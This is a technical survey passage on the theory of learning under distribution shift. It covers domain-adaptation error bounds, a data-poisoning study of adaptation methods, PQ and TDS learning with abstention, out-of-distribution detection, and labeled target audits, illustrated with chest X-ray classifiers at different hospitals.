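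Wu and colleagues propose a weaker form of alignment that only requires the features' density ratio to be bounded. If the hospital with more pneumonia is the source, a bound of about 1.5 is enough to allow a perfect predictor for both hospitals, because patients without pneumonia make up 65.8% of the source and 98.8% of the target. This removes the conflict with class frequencies, but the wrong classes can still end up aligned. To rule that out, they also assume, among other things, that the encoder maps nearby inputs to nearby features and that the data form suitable separate, connected groups.

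### Hidden label swaps

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, proved a lower bound on the target error alone. Let M be the average difference between the source and target label probabilities of the same feature, and let D be the total difference between the two feature distributions. Then

Err_T(h) ≥ M − Err_S(h) − D.

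A predictor with few source errors follows the source labels, so it must be wrong wherever the target labels differ. With M = 40%, Err_S(h) = 1% and D = 2%, the target error is at least 37%. Training lowers Err_S(h) and D, which raises this lower bound unless M also falls.

Clusters of points in a plane illustrate this. In one case, source and target points both have label 1 in the upper half. In another, the target points have label 1 in the lower half instead. The method receives the same data in both cases, so it chooses the same encoder, which gives a target error of 0 in one case and 1 in the other. In a third case, two encoders are equally good by every measure available to the method, but only one matches the right classes.

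The researchers then tried to push real networks toward the wrong match by adding misleading ("poisoned") examples to the source data. They tested six adaptation methods on standard collections of digits and office objects. When they added 10% poisoned data, target accuracy fell to almost 0% in some cases. With poisoned digit data, the networks aligned clusters of one digit in one collection with clusters of a different digit in the other.

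The experiment shows that methods with good results on standard tests can match the wrong classes after a fairly small change to their training data. Low source error and well-aligned features would not be enough to rule this out in a safety case. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary shifts cause such failures, because an attacker designed the examples, and some of them were target images with false labels.

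### Shift multiaccuracy: a tighter bound that keeps λ

Work from 2026 has made the upper bound tighter. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces the source error and the divergence with a single quantity, the *shift multiaccuracy error*:

SMAE(H, h) = sup over f in H of (Pr_T[h(x) ≠ f(x)] − Err_S(f)).

It is small if, for every classifier f in H, h and f disagree on target inputs at most slightly more often than f errs on the source. Its definition uses labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs but no target labels. The classifier h doesn't have to belong to H, so developers could assess a large network against a small, simple class. Stavropoulos proves that

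Err_T(h) ≤ SMAE(H, h) + λ.

The proof starts like that of the older bound, with Err_T(h) ≤ Err_T(h*) + Pr_T[h ≠ h*], where h* is the classifier in H with the smallest joint error. The disagreement Pr_T[h ≠ h*] is at most Err_S(h*) + SMAE(H, h), by the definition of SMAE. The errors of h* on S and T add up to λ.

The gain is largest when every classifier in H makes many source errors. In the earlier example, the only classifier in H errs on 10% of inputs under both S and T, and the older bound is 30%. The shift multiaccuracy error is 0 − 10% = −10% and λ is 20%, so the new bound is exactly 10%.

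Stavropoulos also shows how to make the new quantity small. It is at most the multiaccuracy error plus a measure of how much h's disagreement with the classifiers in H differs between S and T. The multiaccuracy error is the same quantity with source inputs in place of target inputs. An existing algorithm can bring it close to 0 by calling an ordinary learner many times, though the resulting classifier may make random choices. Unlike the older bound, this one then has no separate term for the source error of the best classifier in H.

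The unknown part of the problem is still in λ, as Stavropoulos acknowledges. For the rule "always 0" on the odd and even points, with cutoff rules as H, the shift multiaccuracy error is 0.01 whether the even points have label 1 or label 0. Because of λ, the bound is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and we cannot tell from the method's data which case holds.

### Bounds that measure the change in labels

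Other researchers have tried to measure the change in labels, often called *concept shift*, directly instead of using λ. Zhao and colleagues proposed a bound that adds the source error, a divergence, and the average difference between the labeling functions of S and T. Their theorem is false as stated for any class H, because it requires H to contain the labeling functions. The alternating points are a counterexample. A single function labels all of them, so the average difference is 0, and the divergence term for cutoff rules is 0.01. The rule "always 0" has no source error, so the theorem would limit its target error to 1%, but it is wrong on every target point.

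Chen and Xia (2025) also point out, in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, that the source distribution does not determine the label probabilities of inputs the source never produces. If there are such inputs, the average difference between the labeling functions has no definite value.

Their solution is to compare the labels of similar inputs instead of identical ones. They use *optimal transport*, the method behind the Wasserstein distance, to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, and add a small penalty that makes the pairing unique. Let C be the cost of the pairing and K the average difference between the label probabilities of paired inputs. For a classifier whose output is a number between 0 and 1, and with error measured as the average gap between that number and the true label, their bound becomes

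Err_T(h) ≤ Err_S(h) + L·C + K,

where L is the most that the classifier's output can change per unit of distance. If the final decision is 1 for outputs above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, every mistake has a gap of at least 0.5, so the rate of mistakes is at most twice this error.

The bound handles the alternating points correctly. Each odd point has an even neighbor, so C is small, but the two labels in each pair differ, so K is about 1.

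Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, refine the theory and describe the bound as estimable from samples, but the samples from both distributions must be labeled. Unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate C. To estimate K, their method compares each source example's label with the labels of the target examples paired with it, so it needs a random sample from T with true labels.

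The estimate of K can also be too high when identical inputs have different labels. In the earlier example of the shadow on the X-ray, suppose that nothing changes between the hospitals, so K should be about 0. Two random images with the shadow would still have different labels 30% of the time, and two without it 20% of the time, so the estimate would be about 25 percentage points. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this bias, which is zero when identical inputs always have the same label. Their guarantees for the estimates of C and K hold only once the samples exceed a size that depends on the unknown distributions, so they are not finite-sample guarantees in the sense used here.

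In their 2026 experiments, the estimated bound followed the test error on three tasks. One was predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, with 60 enzyme families as the source and each of 120 others as a target. The bound was mostly just above the test error, and changes in the labels accounted for much of it. For photographs, paintings and sketches of objects, the bound was looser but still followed the trend in the test error.

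The 2025 paper says that the method enables "accurate pre-deployment error prediction". To use it this way, a hospital would have to collect and label a random sample of its own images before using the classifier. But with that sample, the hospital could run an ordinary test, which needs no pairing of images and no value for L. If the classifier labeled 300 of these images without a mistake, its target error would be below about 1% with 95% confidence. Chen and Xia's method is more useful for diagnosis, because it can help show whether a rise in error comes from different images or from different labels.

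## Third view: test the unlabeled inputs and refuse when they differ

To use the coverage argument, developers must supply values of B and u for patients who have not yet arrived. Once the new hospital has some images, developers can examine those instead. The third view is to assume nothing about the target inputs, compare them with the source inputs, and let the system abstain where the two differ. Because the system can always abstain, its guarantee can hold for every distribution of target inputs, even one chosen by an adversary.

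*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19 because its training data contained none. The system could not have learned the right labels for the new scans from the older ones, but comparing the two sets could have shown that some of the new scans were different. The system could then have left those to a radiologist.

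### The gap between two labels

Suppose one of the cutoff rules, which give label 1 below the cutoff and 0 above it, labels every input correctly at both hospitals. In a source sample of 3,000, the largest input with label 1 is 0.42 and the smallest with label 0 is 0.50.

Every cutoff in this gap fits the source data perfectly. All of them give label 1 up to 0.42 and label 0 from 0.50, so the labels outside the gap are certain, even if those inputs are much more common at the new hospital. A learner that refuses the inputs inside the gap therefore makes no errors.

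It also refuses few source inputs. If a stretch just below the true cutoff holds a share q of the source, the chance that all 3,000 source examples miss it is (1 − q)^3000. The same is true of a stretch just above the cutoff. So, with 95% confidence, the whole gap holds at most about 0.25% of the source.

Any share of the target inputs can fall in the gap. If all of them equal 0.46, the learner refuses them all. It has no better option, because the source data don't show whether 0.46 has label 1 or 0.

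The same reasoning bounds the error of a fixed classifier. Suppose its cutoff is 0.46, and 200 of 1,000 target inputs lie between 0.42 and 0.46 and 30 lie between 0.46 and 0.50. The classifier can be wrong in only one of these ranges, depending on whether the true cutoff is below or above 0.46, so it is wrong on at most 200 inputs, or 20%. In general, if the true rule belongs to H, a classifier's error on target inputs is at most the highest rate at which it disagrees there with any rule in H that fits all the source labels. Unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate that rate.

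### PQ learning: refusing single inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to every class H of finite VC dimension. They call the model *PQ learning*, after their letters for the source and target distributions. The learner receives labeled source examples and unlabeled target inputs, and returns a classifier h together with a set of inputs on which to use it. It refuses all other inputs. The model assumes that one rule f in H gives the correct label of every input under both S and T. For every such pair, the learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

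Pr_S[x is refused] + Pr_T[x is accepted and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The first term counts refusals on the source, because no learner can promise few refusals on every target.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps.

1. Train h on the source examples. Since f makes no errors on them, a learner that minimizes errors finds an h that makes none either.
2. Search H for the classifier c that agrees with h on every source example and disagrees with it on as many of the accepted target inputs as possible.
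3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the target sample, refuse every input on which they disagree and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the cutoff example, suppose h has its cutoff at 0.46 and ε is 5%. In the first round, a cutoff just above 0.42 disagrees with h on 200 of the 1,000 target inputs, so the algorithm refuses everything between the two cutoffs. In the second round, the best remaining choice is a cutoff of 0.50, which disagrees with h on 30 inputs, or 3%. This is below ε, so the algorithm stops and accepts those 30. It has refused 20% of the target sample, and its errors are at most 3%.

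An ordinary learning program can carry out step 2. With n source examples, developers give it each source example n + 1 times with the label h assigns, and each accepted target input once with the opposite of the label h assigns. The classifier with the fewest errors on this data set is the required c. Each round refuses more than a share ε of the target sample, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

Errors are rare because f is itself a candidate for c. It agrees with h on every source example, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the target sample, the algorithm could not have stopped. Refusals on the source are rare because the algorithm never refuses an example in its source sample, and a class of finite VC dimension cannot produce refusal regions that contain none of a large source sample but much of S.

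With n source examples, n target inputs and VC dimension d, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the target error is at most 2ε* and the source refusal rate at most ε*, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

For cutoff rules with n = 3,000 and 95% confidence, this limits errors to 34% and refusals to 17%, far worse than the limits from the direct argument about the gap. With a million examples of each kind, the limits fall to 2.2% and 1.1%. For linear classifiers on 1,600 features, the error limit is still 86% with a million examples.

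In ordinary learning with a perfect rule in H, the error shrinks roughly like d/n. Here it shrinks like √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as many examples. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on √(d/n) by more than logarithmic factors, even with unlimited unlabeled target data.

A learner that decides what to refuse without seeing any target inputs cannot have such a guarantee. If h makes even one mistake, the target may consist of copies of that input, each of which looks normal. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained classifiers on eight lowercase letters, then built a target set in which half of the images were near-copies of a few misclassified ones. SelectiveNet, a network that learns which inputs to refuse from source data alone, failed on the copies. It did well on a second target set that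 mixed in capital letters, where almost all the inputs it refused were capitals. A simplified form of their method trains a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and refuses those that look like target inputs. With a suitable threshold, it refused few source inputs and had low error on both target sets.

### Accepting or rejecting the whole sample

Rejectron relies on a program that finds the classifier with the fewest errors, and for many simple classes of classifiers no efficient program is known. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for guarantees that an efficient algorithm can meet. In their model, *TDS learning*, the learner either rejects the whole target sample or accepts it and returns a classifier for all target inputs. The learner must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ.

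- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, its classifier has a target error of at most ε. This version assumes that λ = 0. In general, the limit is a constant times λ, plus ε.
- *Completeness*: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the definition by rejecting everything.

Testing whether the two input distributions are equal takes far too much data. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026) point out in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* that checking whether black-and-white pictures with n pixels are uniformly distributed takes about 2^(n/2) samples, or 10^15 for ten-by-ten pictures. As with the HΔH-divergence, the test only needs to detect differences that a limited class of functions can reveal. For differences of size ε and a class of VC dimension d, this takes on the order of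 d/ε² samples.

Klivans and colleagues apply this idea to *halfspaces*, the rules that compare a weighted sum of the features with a cutoff. Their test compares *moments*. The first moments are the averages of single features, the second are the averages of products of two features, and so on. In the basic case, the source features are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. The algorithm then works as follows.

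1. Estimate every moment of the target inputs up to a chosen degree. Reject if any of them differs noticeably from the corresponding source moment.
2. Otherwise, write the labels as +1 and −1, fit the polynomial p of degree k that best predicts them on the source data, and classify each input by the sign of p.

The test works because the squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is itself a polynomial, of degree 2k. Its average depends only on moments up to degree 2k, so if those match, two polynomials that are close on the source are also close on the target. The true rule f is not a polynomial, but for halfspaces it always lies between two polynomials whose average squared gap on the source is small. If the moments match, this gap is also small on the target, and p is close to the lower polynomial there. Since f lies between the two polynomials, p is also close to f on the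 target.

The number of moments grows quickly with the degree k. With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 and 350 billion up to degree 8. The running time is d^O(k) for d features, and halfspaces need k to be about 1/ε².

When λ = 0, Klivans and colleagues have a faster method, which resembles the use of the gap in the cutoff example. If both labels appear in a moderately large source sample, the learner can locate the boundary very precisely and count the target inputs that fall where the remaining candidates disagree. If only one label appears, the boundary is too far from the bulk of the data to locate. The learner then checks moments up to degree about log(1/ε), which is enough to show that few target inputs lie beyond any such boundary. It then gives every input the same label.

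### How the two models relate, and what they cost

A PQ learner can easily be turned into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole sample if the PQ learner refuses many target inputs. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved that, conversely, an efficient TDS learner for a class can be converted into an efficient PQ learner for the same class when the learners must work with every source distribution.

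If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ standard without refusing anything. If it rejects, its rejections can help distinguish target inputs from source inputs. If we start with m source inputs, which the learner would accept, and replace them one at a time with target inputs until it tends to reject, at least one replacement must raise the probability of rejection by about 1/m or more. The learner's response to that one input is therefore weak evidence of which distribution the input came from. The conversion combines many such weak signals to split the inputs into regions. The PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier in regions where the TDS learner accepts, refuses regions that consist almost entirely of target inputs, and can assign any label in regions with almost no target inputs.

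This result also shows that, without assumptions about the source, TDS learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas (an "or" of several "and" conditions), for which researchers have long sought an efficient algorithm. Earlier work had proved the same for PQ learning. The difficulty disappears if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the target sample.

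The table lists the main known complexity bounds for TDS learning. O(·) and Ω(·) denote upper and lower bounds up to constant factors, and a tilde means that logarithmic factors are also ignored.

| True or best rule | Source inputs | λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace with boundary through the origin | Bell curves | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε, with error O(λ) + ε |
| Any halfspace | Bell curves | 0 | Time d^O(log 1/ε) |
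| Any halfspace | Bell curves | Any | Time between d^Ω(1/ε) and d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Convex region | Bell curves | 0 | At least 2^(0.04d) source or target examples, for large d |
| Any halfspace | Unrestricted | 0 | At least as hard as learning DNF formulas |

With d = 100 features and ε = 10%, ignoring constants, d^(log 1/ε) is about 40,000, d^(1/ε) is 10^20 and d^(1/ε²) is 10^200. Stavropoulos proved the lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for a version of the problem that uses the shift multiaccuracy error. The bound applies to algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, as most common techniques do.

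Upper limits are still improving for more complex rules. For rules that combine the answers of k halfspaces, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, reduced the degree of the polynomials that the moment test needs at a fixed accuracy from exponential in k to about k^5. The degree appears in the exponent of the running time, so this shortens the running time greatly, though k^5 is already 243 for three halfspaces.

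The efficient algorithms assume that the source inputs follow a bell curve or a similarly regular distribution, which the pixels of an X-ray do not. For large neural networks on real images, the theory currently describes what a guarantee would look like but offers no practical algorithm that achieves one.

### What the input test cannot detect

Both models replace the assumption about inputs but keep one about labels. PQ learning assumes a single labeling rule from a known class, and TDS learning either makes the same assumption or includes λ in its error bound.

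Suppose the radiologists at the new hospital label images differently, so the true cutoff there is 0.30, and 250 of the 1,000 target inputs lie between 0.30 and 0.42. All the rules that fit the source data agree on these inputs, so the learner accepts all 250 and misclassifies them, and no test of the unlabeled inputs could reveal the errors.

Klivans and colleagues use an extreme case of this to prove that λ cannot be removed from the limit in TDS learning. In their case, the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, but every label is reversed. Completeness then requires the learner to accept, although a classifier with few source errors is wrong on nearly every target input. Soundness permits this because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues treat a small λ as a realistic assumption.

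Of the two impossibility theorems of 2010, abstention helps only with Theorem 1, where the inputs differ and a sound TDS learner rejects. In Theorem 2, the inputs are similar but λ is large. In the example with odd and even points, every cutoff rule that fits the source labels gives label 0 to all the target points except possibly one, so Rejectron refuses almost nothing. If the even points have label 1, almost all of its answers are wrong.

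The guarantees of PQ learning weaken considerably when even the best rule in H makes a few errors. Suppose this rule errs on at most a share η of inputs under both S and T. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can then guarantee that its target error and its source refusal rate are both below √(η/8). For η = 1%, this bound is 3.5%.

### When the learner refuses too much

A PQ learner may refuse a larger share of target inputs than of source inputs. The difference is at most the *total variation distance* between the two input distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. This distance is close to 1 for Mount Sinai and NIH, since Zech and colleagues' network could nearly always identify the hospital, so the learner could refuse every target input and stay within the limit.

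If H is a rich class, such as large networks, it probably contains a network that agrees with h on every Mount Sinai image in the sample and gives the opposite answer on nearly every NIH image. Rejectron would find this network in step 2 and refuse nearly all the NIH images, even if h labeled them correctly. A smaller class would lead to fewer refusals but might not contain the true rule.

Coverage makes refusals rarer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that target inputs with a density ratio of at most B add at most B times the source refusal rate to the target refusal rate. The target refusal rate is therefore at most B · Pr_S[x is refused] + u, where u is the share of target inputs with a higher ratio. If the learner refuses 0.1% of source inputs, B is 10 and u is 2%, it refuses at most 3% of target inputs. Low error no longer requires good coverage, but without good coverage the system may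 refuse too many inputs to be useful.

In TDS learning, completeness guarantees acceptance only when the training and test inputs have the same distribution. A learner may reject after a small and harmless change, such as a new metal marker in the corner of each X-ray, and still satisfy the definition.

The PQ error limit counts accepted mistakes as a share of all target inputs, so the error rate on accepted inputs can be higher than the limit. For example, if a system refuses 90% of images and its accepted mistakes are 1% of all images, it is wrong on 10% of the images it accepts.

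Refusals may also fall mostly on certain patients. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system trained mainly on one group may refuse members of other groups much more often. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data, even if it costs more, or not using machine learning at all.

### Learning to recognize unfamiliar inputs

Without a target sample, many practical systems still try to refuse inputs. *Out-of-distribution detection* trains a detector on source data alone to flag any input from a class absent from that data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when a finite-sample guarantee for such a detector is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper.

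Without restrictions on the distributions, they prove this is impossible for any class H that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. The simplest obstacle is overlap. Suppose the source data and the unfamiliar data both consist entirely of the same kind of image, and a share α of deployment images are unfamiliar. Accepting this kind of image gives an error of α, and flagging it gives 1 − α. The better choice depends on α, which cannot be learned from source data.

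Even when overlap is ruled out, Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable for classes of finite VC dimension, under mild conditions that ordinary neural networks meet when there are infinitely many possible inputs. They also prove that if there are only finitely many possible source distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds, which requires that for each source distribution, a single classifier in H is nearly optimal on the source and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany it.

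PQ learning avoids these impossibility results because it does not have to flag an unfamiliar input when all the candidate rules agree on its label, and because it has a sample of the target inputs.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection is impossible if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, because any finite sample is compatible with too many different source distributions. This holds even when the necessary sample size can depend on the unknown distribution and the learner can tell when it has enough data. The result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

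Detection becomes possible if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every source input. The detector accepts exactly the inputs within τ of some source example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input and refuses fewer source inputs as the sample grows. Developers can measure that refusal rate on fresh source data and stop collecting examples when it is low enough. If the source inputs also lie within a region of known, limited width, developers can fix a sufficient sample size in advance. A limit on how abruptly the probability density changes can replace the distance τ. For X-rays, developers would still have to justify τ for images nobody has seen, and they would need a better measure than pixel distance.

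Unlabeled deployment data can also help train a detector. In *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2024) use a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs without knowing which are which. They train a classifier on source data, then calculate how further training on each deployment input, with its predicted label, would change the classifier's parameters. They mark inputs with unusually large changes in the dominant direction as probable outliers and train a detector to separate them from the source data. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the detector wrongly accepted 1.88% of unfamiliar images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones, compared with 7.80% for the closest earlier method.

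Du and colleagues prove limits on the error of both steps, under conditions that include large samples and a large enough difference between the changes caused by source and deployment inputs. They also assume that the familiar part of the deployment data comes from the source distribution itself. A new hospital that takes X-rays with a different scanner would not fit this assumption, even if its patients had no unfamiliar diseases.

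## Fourth view: label a sample of deployment inputs

The first three views use no labels from the new hospital, so each needs an assumption about them. The fourth view is to collect some through a *target audit*, in which developers draw a random sample of the new hospital's images, have experts label them, and count the classifier's mistakes.

The strongest argument for an audit is that it requires no assumption about S. It is the ordinary test from the first section, run on cases from T, so its bound applies to Err_T(h) even if the two hospitals differ in their inputs, their labels or both. The impossibility theorems don't apply, because they concern methods that have no target labels. In the example with odd and even points, one labeled even point is enough to show which labeling is true.

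### How many labels an audit needs

If a fixed classifier has target error p, its number of mistakes on n random target cases follows a binomial distribution. Suppose it makes k mistakes. The exact upper bound on its error, with confidence 1 − δ, is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = δ, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k.

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors. For any p above the bound, that probability is below δ, so developers can rule those values out. For 30 errors in 3,000 labels, the bound is about 1.4% with 95% confidence, slightly lower than the 1.7% from the simpler inequality in Langford's tutorial.

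If the classifier makes no errors on n labeled inputs, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, as in the first section. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million labels, or about 4.7 million if the classifier makes one mistake. At a minute per label, 3 million labels take 50,000 hours.

These are the smallest audits that can succeed, and a good classifier may still fail them. Suppose we want to show that the error is below 1%, and the true error is 0.5%. An audit of 300 labels succeeds only if the classifier makes no mistakes on them, which happens 22% of the time. An audit of 1,950 labels allows up to 12 mistakes and succeeds about 81% of the time.

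Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many more labels developers need when they make the same claim about several groups of cases. If the true error rate is 5%, developers need 179 labels to have an 80% chance of showing that at most 10% of outputs are wrong. To show this for 50 groups at once, with 95% confidence in all the claims together, they need 450 labels per group. The gap between the true rate and the 10% limit matters far more than the number of groups. If the true rate is 9%, they need 13,407 labels per group instead of 450.

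### An audit for every class

Han and colleagues, whose impossibility result for label-free prediction sets was described earlier, designed an audit that meets their per-class requirement. The audit chooses a separate score threshold for each of the K classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting prediction sets contain the true label for at least a fraction 1 − α of the target inputs in every class.

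For each class, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Take m labeled target inputs from the class and sort the scores of their true label from lowest to highest.
2. Find the smallest k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ/(2K).
3. Use the k-th lowest score as the threshold. If no k up to m qualifies, set the threshold to infinity, so that every set includes this label.

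The threshold is too low only if at least k of the m scores fall below the lowest valid threshold. Each score does so with probability at most 1 − α, so the chance that the threshold is too low is at most δ/(2K) for one class and at most δ/2 for at least one of the K classes. A second guarantee, that no threshold is much too high, fails with probability at most the remaining δ/2.

A finite threshold requires (1 − α)^m to be at most δ/(2K). With two classes, α = 10% and 95% confidence, m must be at least 42 labels per class. With smaller samples the guarantee still holds, but only because the sets always include the label.

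Getting thresholds within ε of the lowest valid ones takes on the order of K·ε^−2·log K labels in total, if the scores are not too sparse near those thresholds. Halving ε takes four times as many labels, as is usual when estimating a quantile from a random sample. The factor K comes from each class having its own threshold, and the factor log K comes from requiring all the thresholds to be right at once. Ignoring constants, going from 10 classes to 100 multiplies the total by 20. Han and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no procedure that fixes the number of labels per class in advance can improve on this order.

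Rare classes also increase the number of labels needed, because a random sample contains few of them. If 1.2% of the new hospital's patients have pneumonia, getting 42 pneumonia cases takes 3,500 labeled images on average. Labeling only the images that look like pneumonia would require fewer labels, but the sample would miss the atypical cases on which the classifier is most likely to fail. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues needed 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in all. When they drew that many at random from a population whose most common class was ten times as frequent as its rarest, an average of 59% of the classes had fewer than 91 labels.

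Their experiments show why the per-class check is useful. They calibrated prediction sets on source data, aiming for 90% coverage, and measured how often the sets contained the true label on target data. The first two rows are tests of recognizing human actions from body movements, and the others are tests on images.

| Change from source to target | Classes | All inputs, one shared threshold | Worst class, one shared threshold | Worst class, a threshold per class |
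|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people | 60 | 88% | 70% | 77% |
| A different motion sensor | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise added to photographs | 100 | 84% | 39% | 67% |
| Clip art to photographs | 65 | 98% | 19% | 86% |
| Sketches to photographs | 345 | 97% | 46% | 62% |

For clip art, overall coverage was well above the goal, but the sets for one class missed the true label four times in five. Separate source thresholds helped a great deal with clip art but not at all with the new sensor, and the source thresholds alone gave no indication of whether they would help.

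The audit's guarantee also requires larger sets. In the test on new people, every class had a finite threshold once there were at least 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in all. At 79 labels per class, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration on the same labels, which gives no joint guarantee. At 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

### Using other data to save labels

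Source data can replace many target labels when the task is to learn a classifier. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, assume that the best classifier in H for the source is also the best for the target. They use an exponent ρ to measure how quickly target error falls as a classifier's source error approaches its minimum. For every classifier in H, the excess target error raised to the power ρ is at most a constant times the excess source error.

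Cutoff rules illustrate this. Suppose target inputs are spread evenly around the true cutoff, but source inputs thin out near it, so that moving the cutoff by a distance t adds t to the target error and only t² to the source error. Then ρ is 2. If the labels contain no noise, 10,000 source examples reduce the source error to about 1/10,000, which puts the learned cutoff within about 1/100 of the true one. About 100 target labels would locate it equally well. In general, as *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) states, n source labels are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) target labels.

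Hanneke and Kpotufe's method achieves the best possible rate without needing the value of ρ. It takes the classifiers with nearly the lowest source error and picks the one with the lowest error on the target labels. Extra unlabeled inputs are much less useful than labels. *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (2018) proves limits on learning that hold even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly, so more unlabeled data cannot improve the rate.

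None of this shortens the audit of a fixed classifier. Source labels reduce the number of target labels needed only under an assumption that links S and T, and the audit's main advantage is that it makes no such assumption. Even with one, source labels may not be enough. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) describes an audit of a clothing classifier that will also have to work on images rotated by 20 degrees. Under the stated limit on the shift, labeling both kinds of image achieved the required precision, but labeling only unrotated images did not, no matter how many were labeled.

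Unlabeled target inputs can make an audit more precise without any link to S. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a second model that predicts, for each target image, how likely the classifier is to be wrong. The estimate of target error is then

error rate on the labeled images + ω · (average prediction on all images − average prediction on the labeled images).

If the labeled sample contains too few difficult images, the second term raises the estimate. The predictions can be poor or biased without biasing the estimate, because their bias cancels in the difference. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, prove that with the best choice of ω, the estimate's variance in large samples is never higher than with the labels alone. They extend the method to the rates of missed cases and false alarms, which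 a hospital would want to know separately.

The number of labels saved depends on how well the second model predicts mistakes. When unlabeled images far outnumber labeled ones, Zou and colleagues' formula implies that the variance falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between predicted and actual mistakes. With r = 0.8, 3,000 labels give as precise an estimate as about 8,300 labels alone. Rare mistakes are harder to predict this well. Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of images, and the second model flags 2% of images, including half of the mistakes. Then r is only 0.34, and 3,000 labels are equivalent to about 3,400. *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) tries to get more from the second model by using its full probability distribution over the possible answers.

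The exact binomial bound is still better for a safety case about a very low error rate, because the guarantee for prediction-powered estimates holds only in the limit of large samples, and an audit that finds no mistakes gives no information about r.

### The limits of an audit

An audit's bound holds for the distribution the sample came from. If a hospital labels images from July, the bound covers July's patients, scanners and reporting habits. Extending it to January requires an assumption about how the two months are related, which is the original problem again, although the data may differ much less between two months at one hospital than between two hospitals.

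The sample must also be random. At many hospitals, the patients with confirmed diagnoses are mainly those who came back or had further tests, and they are sicker than average. An audit of their images bounds the error only for that group.

Labels often arrive late. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studies classifiers that screen messages to and from language models for harmful content. If such a classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, nothing reveals the fall until labels arrive, and a periodic evaluation may find it only after days or weeks.

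Labels can also be wrong. To save on human labeling, *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) used a language model to label messages as safe or unsafe. The model's labels matched human labels on 92% of items in one data set and 93% in another. A classifier's true error is at most its rate of disagreement with the labels plus the error rate of the labels. If 7% of the labels are wrong, an audit that bounds the disagreement at 1.4% bounds the true error only at 8.4%. An audit that aims to bound the true error at one in a million would need labels that are wrong less often than that.

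### When a certified system meets new traffic

Priye and colleagues studied systems that answer only when a confidence score is high enough. They used labeled samples to certify that at least 90% of the answers were right, then measured what happened to the certificate after the data changed. In one task, the system sorted requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wanted. Requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the certification pool and 18.18% of the official test set, so a certificate from the pool did not carry over to the test set.

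In controlled experiments that varied the share of out-of-scope requests, the share of correct answers under the old certificate fell to 75.3% when those requests reached 30% of traffic. This was a label shift, so reweighting could repair it. Reweighting with the true class frequencies brought the share of correct answers back to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated frequencies, it answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of them right, short of the 90% goal.

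They also turned some confident, correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Every density ratio was therefore 1, so reweighting by inputs had no effect. When the change affected 5% of these answers, recertifying with fresh labels restored the share of correct answers to 91.3%, and the system answered about half of the requests. At 10%, no run produced a certificate, so the system answered nothing.

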